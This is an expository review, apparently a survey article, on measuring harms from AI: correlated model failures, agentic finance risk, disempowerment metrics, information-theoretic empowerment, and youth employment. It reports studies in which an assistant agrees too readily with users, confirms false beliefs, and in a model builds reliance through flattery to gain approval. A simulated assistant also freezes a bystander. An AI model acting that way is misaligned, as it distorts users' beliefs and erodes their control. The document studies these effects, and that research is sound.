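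Toups and colleagues still preferred the simpler baseline. They argued that a case is only hard for a particular person or model, so any correction for difficulty would depend on whose difficulty the researcher chose. An image that three models get wrong may be easy for a person. Ten people labelled the facial emotions in one dataset, and the systems failed together more often on images the labellers disagreed about. But they also failed together on some images that nearly all the labellers agreed about.

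The same study compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' errors did, so a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the decision-makers share an algorithm. On images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the two models failed together about as often as they would if their errors were independent, which suggests that some of the overlap arose because some images were harder to judge.

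But for the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, and for the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' overlap in errors did not vary significantly with skin tone, though it should have risen for darker skin if those images were simply harder for everyone. This suggests that the models share a weakness, but the evidence comes from only two models.

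Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much depends on the baseline. Garg and Raghavan had each co-written earlier papers that raised concerns about monoculture. This time they used a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = σ(aθ + d)

Here θ is a model's ability, d reflects how easy the question is, and a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ turns the result into a probability. When Jo and colleagues treated every question as equally difficult, the models' errors were strongly correlated, but much of the correlation disappeared once they let difficulty vary, and some correlations became slightly negative.

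This doesn't show that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If the models all get a question wrong because they share a flaw, the method may treat the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the agreement between them appeared to come almost entirely from question difficulty. The models' similarity became visible only when the researchers added other companies' models for comparison. The method therefore works worst when all the available models are alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so finding no excess correlation may only mean that the baseline was too flexible.

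Jo and colleagues advise researchers to choose baselines for theoretical reasons and to report how the result changes with the baseline. In their larger dataset, of 451 mostly open models, the models clustered more by developer and family than by skill at particular subjects, which they took as evidence of some real monoculture. For the smaller dataset, they could not decide between the two explanations.

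*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by leaving out the two models it compares when it estimates how tempting each wrong answer is. This prevents a mistake that only those two models make from being attributed to the question itself, although a mistake that all the models share can still be.

The right baseline depends on the question. An official who wants to find people with no working alternative can count joint failures without asking why they happen. But if the official is considering whether to require hospitals to buy from different suppliers, the baseline needs to account for how difficult each case is, because a different supplier won't help with an image that nobody can read.

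### Similar answers to open questions

A request for a poem or a business idea has no single right answer, so researchers have to measure similarity instead of shared failure. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to various language models. The models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the responses. Someone who switches models may therefore get little extra variety.

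The best-known study of this kind is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper about AI and legal judgements, reports that the Jiang study found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models are even more alike.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this evidence. The original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but answers to the same prompt would be more alike even if different people had written them independently. With a stricter baseline, some excess similarity remained, but much of the original effect came from answering the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the study's main example, that models' metaphors about time fall into two groups, and found that changing the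 prompt reliably made answers more varied. They don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind exists.

Researchers can also reach different conclusions about uniformity depending on whether they compare wording or strategy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied code from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. AI assistants seem to have made the style and details of the code more uniform. For example, more of it used 42 as the "seed" for a random-number generator. But competitors' general approaches to the problems stayed varied.

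None of these studies shows that people were harmed. Identical thank-you letters may harm nobody, but research teams that all pursue the same idea could miss a discovery. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow what people do with the models' answers.

### Agents in finance

Banks usually protect themselves by spreading risk across many borrowers, who rarely all get into trouble at once. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that this protection fails when many AI agents run on the same foundation model. Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as placing trades, as well as making predictions. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

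Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank divides its money equally among its agents, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance per day of making a mistake of its own that loses its share. Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 0.1 per cent of days. If the agents err independently, the bank loses about 6 per cent of its money on such days with 100 agents, but about 2 per cent with 1,000, because a large share of the agents is then less likely to err on the same day.

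If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance per day that a fault in the shared model makes every agent lose its share, those days become the worst 0.1 per cent, and the bank loses everything on them, whether it has 100 agents or 1,000. Adding agents dilutes the individual mistakes but not the shared fault, because each new agent has that fault too. The shared fault creates what Nagaraj and Lee call a floor under the risk.

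In their model, separating agents from one another can stop a failure in one from spreading, but the floor falls only if someone prevents the fault or makes fewer agents depend on the same AI model. Monitoring doesn't lower the floor, because they assume that a reviewer can't stop an irreversible action in time. This assumption is plausible for a payment that nobody can recall, but less so for a trade that an exchange can cancel. Agents can also fail together without a shared fault, such as when they copy one another more in stressed markets. A shared model also attracts attackers when the potential gain from an attack grows with the number of agents but the cost doesn't.

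The argument shows what would happen if a fault affected every agent, but not how likely such a fault is. Researchers can't estimate that likelihood from the outcome homogenisation ratio either, because the ratio describes failures that have already happened in ordinary use. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave estimating them from real data to later work. A bank's own limits might contain the damage. If strict trading limits saved half the agents from the fault, the worst loss would be 50 per cent instead of 100.

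### From test results to people's lives

In most of this research, the "individual" whom every system fails is an item in a dataset. Failure on an item doesn't necessarily mean harm to a person, since someone whose spoken command fails three times can repeat it more clearly. The pymetrics hiring records come much closer to showing real harm because they follow the same people across employers.

The software recommended against 41.8 per cent of all applications. If that rate applied to every position and the decisions were independent, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would fail at all four. The actual figure was 10 per cent, a ratio of about 3. For ten positions, the expected figure is about 0.02 per cent and the actual figure was 4 per cent, a ratio of about 250. These ratios are rough because they use the overall rate, whereas Bommasani and colleagues based their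 baseline on the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied to. But they show again that the ratio and the harm can move in opposite directions, since a smaller share of the people who sent ten applications failed everywhere, yet their ratio is far higher.

Bommasani and colleagues also simulated applicants who apply more widely. Applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

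To check their baseline, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce, and they suggest that the excess in their own data may be specific to having one vendor assess everyone. However, the earlier researchers had designed their applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary in ability and experience, so some would face more rejections than others even if every employer used its own recruiters. A fairer comparison would use real applicants whom separate employers had assessed without a common vendor.

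Shared errors between models also don't determine outcomes across a whole market. Kim and colleagues used language models to rate 60 real CVs and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using randomly chosen language models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3 per cent who would get none if the employers ranked at random. In a second simulation, each employer could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. On average, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the employers used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. This average excludes applicants who found no job.

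*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in overall welfare in one mathematical model of hiring where employers rely on the same advice, and concludes that the danger in that model doesn't seem grave. But total welfare can stay high while some people do very badly, so this result doesn't answer the concern about people who are rejected everywhere.

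Markets also react to the choices models make. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose carriers, and prices, capacity and ratings change in response. The models agreed extremely closely on the first day, but whether that agreement lasted depended on the market's rules, not on which models took part. Testing only the first day would therefore have been a poor guide to how much the models agreed later.

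A better test of the ratio's predictive validity would use cases where an employer replaces its screening software. Researchers could check whether the employer starts to interview people whom other employers using the old software had rejected. If it rejects the same people as before, the shared software probably wasn't the cause of the rejections. Researchers could also check whether applicants in markets with high ratios stay unemployed longer, after allowing for their qualifications and the number of vacancies.

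Researchers would still need to measure severity separately. The formula counts a misheard voice command the same as a missed cancer, and it gives no extra weight to someone who has been out of work for a year. It also doesn't account for recourse. If the three lenders all reject the same 20 of every 1,000 applicants, and a human reviewer at one of them later approves 10 of the 20, the number of people without a loan halves, but a ratio calculated from the models' decisions is still 20.

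Researchers also can't tell from a high ratio whether institutions use the same model. Toups and colleagues couldn't test whether shared components explained their results, because the companies disclosed so little about their systems. In the pymetrics records, 142 pairs of employers had at least one model in common, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Most of the overlap in rejections must therefore have come from different models, which often relied on the same stored game results. An employer can't detect any of this from its own records, which don't include who else rejected its applicants or what software those employers used.

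## Can loss of human influence be measured?

Researchers who study shared failure can count events such as rejected applications. Loss of influence is harder to observe because people can lose their say over an institution that still serves them well. In the gradual disempowerment scenario, where institutions need people less and less, the economy might even grow faster as people lose influence. Some researchers have looked for signs of lost influence in national statistics or in people's conversations with chatbots, and others have tried to define influence mathematically.

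### Metrics for the economy, culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each of the three systems they discuss, but admit that many of these systems have no external reference point for checking how well they serve people. Each metric could also change for reasons unrelated to a loss of influence, and the table gives one or two rival explanations for each.

| Proposed metric | What else could move it |
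|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Higher rents, or weaker trade unions |
| AI's share of GDP | A change in the price of AI services |
| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | Managers starting to admit how much they already relied on AI |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | More automatic purchases within limits that people set |
| Wealth of AI-heavy industries compared with others | A stock-market bubble |
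| Share of widely consumed content that AI mainly creates | Better software for detecting AI content |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Less embarrassment about reporting them |
| Changes in how culture passes between people | New social media platforms, or migration |
| AI's ability to persuade people and create ideologies | Better models that companies test but never release |
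| Complexity of legislation | More complicated subjects, or bargaining between parties |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Staff shortages that lead officials to use AI for routine paperwork |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Debts or treaties that limit any government's choices |

Kulveit and colleagues would count AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, but this metric is especially sensitive to prices. Suppose people in a hypothetical $20 trillion economy spend $100 billion a year on AI services, or 0.5 per cent of GDP. If the price falls by 90 per cent and people use three times as much, spending falls to $30 billion, or 0.15 per cent of GDP, even though AI is doing more work.

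Labour's share has a steadier baseline, since it has stayed at around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century. A lasting fall would be unusual, but it would still be hard to interpret, because labour's share would fall towards zero in two different futures. In the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich through shares or a basic income but lose their say in economic decisions. In a more hopeful one, people might own the AI companies and direct them through their votes as shareholders.

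The complexity of legislation is a proxy for whether people can understand the law. Tax codes grew long well before language models existed, so a rise in complexity need not involve AI. The metric could also improve while human influence fell, for example if an AI system wrote a short, clear law that no legislator helped shape.

The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is the indicator closest to influence itself. A researcher might measure how often policy moves in the direction that voters prefer. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to give states more power to shape what their citizens think. If a government used AI to persuade the public to support its plans, policy and opinion would agree more often, and the metric would rise even though voters had gained no influence.

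### When adoption isn't a loss

Several of these metrics measure how much people use AI. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many of these proposals don't separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. Everyone might use AI to write all their code without losing any influence that matters, and many people would welcome the help. An adoption metric therefore lacks discriminant validity as a measure of lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question.

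The post suggests combining adoption metrics with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job. Researchers could also ask people whether they feel disempowered. This is cheap, but people may not notice a slow loss of influence, and those an AI system has misled may feel well informed.

Another suggested test is whether people can predict what a system will do. For example, an artist who can produce the picture they have in mind has more control than someone who prompts an image generator and picks the best result. A researcher could ask office staff to predict an AI system's decision in each of 50 cases before they see it. Poor predictions would suggest that the staff don't understand the system. But even accurate predictions wouldn't show that they control it, because people can predict events they can't change, as a prisoner can predict when the guards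 will lock the doors.

The post also proposes using planted errors to find overseers who approve whatever the AI recommends. The number of errors someone catches is meaningful only alongside the number of sound recommendations they reject. Suppose two officials each see 100 recommendations, 20 of which contain planted errors, and each rejects 16 of the 20. The first also rejects 4 of the 80 sound recommendations, and the second rejects 64. Both catch 80 per cent of the errors, but the second also rejects 80 per cent of the sound recommendations, and so isn't distinguishing good ones from bad.

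One commenter replied that testing officials with planted errors would catch many failures of oversight, but that researchers would mostly plant the kinds of errors they already expect. The test would also miss the effect of incentives inside the institution. An official may spot a real mistake and stay silent for fear of legal liability, or report it and wait months for anyone to act. An agency could therefore do well on the test even though its staff rarely change a decision.

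### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Kulveit and colleagues also called for closer monitoring of how AI systems influence their users. The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. They were therefore assessing their employer's product, and they used Anthropic's models to do so. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also helped to write the paper on gradual disempowerment. The researchers published their prompts and rating scales so that others could repeat the work on other assistants.

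The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that any of these is true:

- Their beliefs about reality are inaccurate.
- Their value judgements don't reflect their own values.
- Their actions conflict with their values.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the land is only scrub, or pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature against their actual values. It might also draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

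The definition leaves out several things that people might call disempowerment. Losing a skill doesn't count unless the person needs it to understand the world or to judge and act by their values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower someone who uses GPS. Deferring to an expert doesn't count by itself, and living in a world that conflicts with one's values doesn't count either. Even a prisoner can be empowered under this definition if they understand their situation and act on their own values within it.

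Sharma and colleagues could rarely tell from a transcript what a user's values were, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor could disempower a patient, because the patient depends on them for treatment and information, but a good doctor doesn't abuse that position. The researchers rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a delusion about a government plot, for example, was rated severe. They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

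Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, rated the rest. To protect privacy, software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' messages.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
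| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user had made value judgements that weren't their own | None found |
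| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% |

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and it seldom invented facts. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Such signs appear only if the user comes back and mentions what happened, so the researchers think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low.

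### How good were the ratings?

To validate the model's ratings, one person rated a sample of conversations, giving 350 ratings across the seven scales. The model's rating was within one level of the human's over 95 per cent of the time. This is an easy standard on a four-level scale. If the human had used each level equally often, a model that always gave "mild" would have been within one level 75 per cent of the time. Because only one person rated the sample, the study also can't show whether two people would have agreed.

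When severe cases are this rare, even a tiny error rate can produce a large share of the count. In a million conversations, a rate of 0.076 per cent means 760 severe cases. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 500 of the 760 would be false alarms. A test with 350 ratings is far too small to detect such an error rate. Removing irrelevant conversations beforehand should have prevented many false alarms, but it also removed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

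Some of what the model flagged doesn't fit the concept well. The scale for treating the AI as an authority also picked up users who made the AI call them "Master", which is the reverse. This was the second most common type among 539 conversations sorted by role. The scale for distorted actions flagged about 50 cases in which users had Claude write whole news articles to detailed specifications, including that software shouldn't detect them as AI writing. The articles' readers might have reason to complain, but the users seem to have got what they wanted. Here the scale seems to have measured delegation, so the objection to adoption metrics applies again.

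### Trends and user ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase.

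The rise began around the time that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started giving feedback. An improvement in the model could also raise the figure. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 400 contain basic mistakes and another 30, or 3 per cent of the total, show potential for disempowerment. If a better model prevents the mistakes in 300 of these conversations and those users no longer leave a rating, the same 30 conversations make up 4.3 per cent of the remaining 700.

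Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret, that the user's actions or value judgements had gone against their own values. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Even so, they suggest that self-report may miss disempowerment, because people who are pleased with a conversation that misled them are unlikely to tell an interviewer that it disempowered them.

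High ratings matter for training too, because developers often use "preference models", which predict the responses people will like. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to help write 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, and generated 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses that a standard preference model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were, so the model neither shared users' apparent preference for such answers nor corrected for it.

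### From conversations to society

Sharma and colleagues rated every conversation separately and couldn't follow users from one to the next, so their rate per conversation can't be converted to a rate per person. In a million conversations, 760 severe cases might involve 760 people once each, or 38 people 20 times each. The researchers calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases a day of severe potential to distort beliefs. But they expect rates to differ substantially between companies' assistants, so Claude's rate may be a poor guide to the others.

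The study does not compare what users did with what they would have done without AI. Some users asked Claude to read tarot cards and tell them whether to leave a partner. They might otherwise have asked a fortune-teller or an opinionated friend. Researchers would need an experiment to find out. They could, for example, give some people an assistant that encourages them to reach their own decisions and others an ordinary one, then interview both groups months later.

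Even an exact count of the people affected wouldn't measure the effect on society. If an assistant misled 1,000 voters in different directions, the election result might not change, whereas misleading one finance minister could affect a whole country. Society could also lose influence without any misleading conversations. A company that replaces 500 staff with AI reduces its need for people, even if none of those staff used a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment.

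They do suggest a way in which one could lead to the other. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the mixed teams are more efficient but their work reflects their members' values less well, important work will gradually become less aligned with what people want. Researchers could test part of this by asking people to state their priorities for a task, such as designing a school timetable, and then giving some of them an AI assistant. The prediction would fail if the timetables made with AI matched their makers' stated priorities as well as those made without it.

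### Counting control in bits

Researchers can use a mathematical measure of influence when they don't know what a person values. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 under the name "empowerment". It is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the person's action and S is the state that follows. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, for an observer who doesn't know which action the person took. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer does know. The difference between them is large when the action strongly affects what happens. "Max" means the calculation uses the mix of actions that gives the highest result.

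Suppose a person has four possible actions, each with a different result. If the person uses all four equally often, an observer starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the result and has none after seeing the action, so empowerment is 2 bits. Now suppose an assistant's behaviour causes two of the actions to lead to one result and the other two to lead to another. The person still has four actions but only two distinct results, so empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

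Many studies use a simpler version called effective empowerment, which calculates mutual information for a given pattern of behaviour without taking the maximum. The two versions can give different values. If three of the four actions lead to the same result and the fourth leads to a different one, the maximum is still 1 bit, because the person could choose each result half the time. If the person uses the four actions equally often, effective empowerment is only 0.81 bits. Someone who always chooses the same action has an effective empowerment of zero, even if every alternative was available to them.

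### An assistant and a bystander

An assistant that helps one person can reduce another person's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, making it harder for other staff to organise their own work. A study of the manager's conversations with the assistant would miss this, because the other staff don't take part in them.

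To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues built simulations on a five-by-five grid. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each try to reach a goal square, and boxes can block their way. An assistant learns to help the user by moving boxes. The researchers calculated the bystander's effective empowerment over the next three steps, then compared it with the result for an assistant that acted at random. The trained assistant had disempowered the bystander if it left them with less empowerment than the random assistant did.

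They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability and trained two versions of the assistant, one to maximise the user's empowerment and the other to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
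| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants didn't always leave the bystander worse off. The difference between the two training methods was statistically significant only for the two more capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. In the runs they examined closely, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move while the user was nearby. The other assistant's calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

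The percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant leaves the box there because moving it never helps the user. A random assistant would sometimes move the box and free the bystander by accident, so the trained assistant counts as disempowering, even though the bystander would have been no better off with no assistant. The definition also counts any fall in empowerment, however small, so the percentages don't measure how much influence bystanders lost.

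Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Someone has to decide how much the bystander's influence should count against the user's, because the formula doesn't determine this. Unlike real people, the simulated bystander never adapts or complains. Exact empowerment is also too hard to calculate in complicated environments.

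### What should a measure of power do?

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, sets four conditions for a measure of power when an AI system can only give advice:

- It makes no assumption about which goals are likely.
- It measures the ability to change outcomes, and ignores good luck.
- It is zero when the advice has no effect, and it matches the power of an AI acting directly when the person always obeys.
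- It supports a single number for the gap between what the person could originally have achieved and what they can achieve now.

Formal empowerment meets the first two conditions but fails the last, because the number of bits doesn't depend on what a person cares about. For example, a tenant who can choose between 16 kinds of wallpaper has 4 bits of control over the walls, even if they can't prevent an eviction.

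Oberman instead measures what people can still guarantee by their own choices, whatever the adviser recommends. The key variable is reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In the paper's simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task, worth 1 to them, and an easy one, worth 0. The person would always choose the hard task if left alone, but the adviser recommends the easy one. If reliance is 0.2, the person follows that advice a fifth of the time and can guarantee an average value of only 0.8.

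Reliance can grow with every message. Suppose each flattering message closes a tenth of the gap between current and total reliance. Reliance rises from 0 to 0.10, then to 0.19, and reaches about 0.65 after ten messages. The person can then guarantee only about 0.35. No single message has a large effect, so a safety test of individual messages would miss the loss.

The length of the relationship matters because an adviser that builds reliance to win approval gives up some approval at first to gain more later. With one set of assumptions, Oberman calculates that building reliance doesn't produce a net gain in approval in sessions of up to 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. The exact number depends on those assumptions, but the result is a reason to test assistants in conversations as long as the ones people have. Many of the severe cases that Sharma and colleagues describe ran to dozens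 or hundreds of exchanges.

Researchers may need two numbers to measure loss of influence. Suppose a kind adviser always recommends the hard task, which the person would have chosen anyway. The person loses nothing in practice, and Oberman's index of disempowerment is zero. But if the person follows the advice 80 per cent of the time, they can guarantee only a 0.2 probability of getting the task they prefer, because they would follow the advice just as often if the adviser recommended a different task. The index is closer to a measure of harm, and this guaranteed probability is closer to a measure of risk.

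Researchers could estimate reliance by planting errors in the AI's advice. If an official would have decided 50 cases correctly alone but accepts the AI's mistake in 40 of them, reliance is about 0.8. Researchers would need similar cases without AI advice to establish what the official would have done alone. The model also assumes that people's goals and unaided abilities stay the same. Oberman acknowledges that abilities can fade with disuse, as when a driver who follows directions for a year can no longer find the way alone.

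### A remote control without labels

Both formal measures have trouble with a case from *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. In it, an AI system gives someone a remote control for the universe but doesn't tell them what the buttons do. The post concludes that this person isn't particularly empowered.

Suppose the remote has 16 unlabelled buttons, each with a different effect. Formal empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, twice as much as for a remote with four labelled buttons. The formula measures how much the choice of button changes the world, whether or not the person knows what each one does. Oberman's measure has a similar weakness. It uses the best strategy that exists, so a person who wants rain could "guarantee" it by pressing the rain button, even if they don't know which button that is.

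One fix is to replace the action in the formula with the result the person is trying to achieve. If the buttons have no labels, knowing that someone wants rain doesn't help an observer predict what will happen, so the mutual information is zero. If the labels only separate eight buttons for weather from eight for everything else, the mutual information is 1 bit. With full labels, it is 4 bits. A researcher could measure this by giving people a goal and recording what they achieve.

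A defender of the original formula could say that people can learn what the buttons do by pressing them. This works if mistakes are harmless and easy to reverse, but one of the buttons might put out the sun. Researchers could account for learning by repeating the test after people have practised safely.

The problem also arises with ordinary tools. Another commenter on the post compared a piano with a programming language that controls sound waves directly. The language can produce any sound, including every note of the piano, yet most people would find it much easier to compose at the piano. An office might likewise give its staff an AI system with hundreds of settings and claim they have full control. Asking staff to make one specific change, such as giving priority to disabled applicants, would test that claim better than counting the settings.

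### One voter and an electorate

Even a good measure of one person's influence can't be summed across people to measure society's. Suppose 1,001 people vote between two candidates, and each is equally likely to choose either one. A single vote decides the result only if the other 1,000 split evenly, which has a probability of about 2.5 per cent. The mutual information between one person's vote and the winner is therefore only about 0.0005 bits, and the 1,001 individual scores add up to about 0.46 bits. But the voters together determine the winner completely, so the electorate's empowerment is 1 bit.

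Now suppose each candidate promises a different policy, but whoever wins relies on the same AI adviser and adopts the same policy. The electorate's influence over policy has fallen from 1 bit to 0, but each voter's score has fallen by only about 0.0005 bits, which no survey or study of individual users could detect. Oberman recognises a similar gap and limits the paper's guarantees to one relationship between a person and an adviser. A cap on AI's influence protects people only if the AI system can't change the cap, and across a whole society, the officials who enforce it may depend on AI too.

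To measure collective influence, researchers would have to treat the electorate as the actor. They could compare towns where a party narrowly won with towns where it narrowly lost, and measure how much their policies differ. If the difference shrank among towns whose governments began to rely on AI, but not among towns that used little of it, that would be evidence that AI had reduced the effect of elections on policy. If it shrank everywhere, the cause might be tighter budgets or new national rules. Such a study would need dozens of close elections and reliable records of which governments used AI and for what.

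## Can society-wide statistics show harm caused by AI?

Governments already publish statistics on jobs, prices and schooling. Dell and Rambachan count employment among the things economists can usually observe directly, so economists seldom have to defend it as a measure, as they would a measure of trust. Even with good employment data, researchers still have to show that AI caused a change, and anyone who wants an overall picture of harm has to combine employment with indicators of very different things.

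### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company serving firms with over 26 million US workers. They followed the full-time staff of a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work language models could do or speed up, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

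The researchers found no sign of mass job losses. Employment grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 per cent with data up to July 2025.

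This comparison shows an effect of AI only if both sets of jobs would have grown at the same rate without it. Older workers provide a partial check, much as white infants did in the study of structural racism. If demand for accountants had fallen for a reason unrelated to AI, employment should have fallen among experienced accountants too, but there was no comparable gap between exposed and other jobs among older workers. The decline among young workers came from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude to automate tasks. It remained when the researchers left out technology firms or computing jobs.

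Education is harder to rule out as a cause. In one version of the analysis, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved this to 9 points. The adjustment correctly removes a rival cause if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, but it wrongly removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that degrees teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

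Early in the pandemic, the exposed jobs also gained ground relative to the least exposed jobs, rising about 13 points by mid-2020. They have lost about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain, and the reversal was complete by November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years. A return to normal can't explain this further decline, though some other lasting change might.

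Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, and differed most on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Bureau weighted the survey may explain some of the difference. ADP's clients are also larger than typical firms, so its data may miss young people who found work at smaller ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the whole economy, and describe them as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

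### The case for remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that much of the apparent effect of AI comes from remote work. Remote work makes new staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers have less reason to hire beginners. Remote work is also most common in the occupations most exposed to AI. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by AI exposure and by remote work had a correlation of 0.77.

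The study used 243 million records of new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Its main outcome was the share of new hires who were junior. It first estimated how this share changed with each kind of exposure separately, then included both in one analysis. The table gives the change in the junior share, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than another.

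| | Analysed separately | Analysed together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

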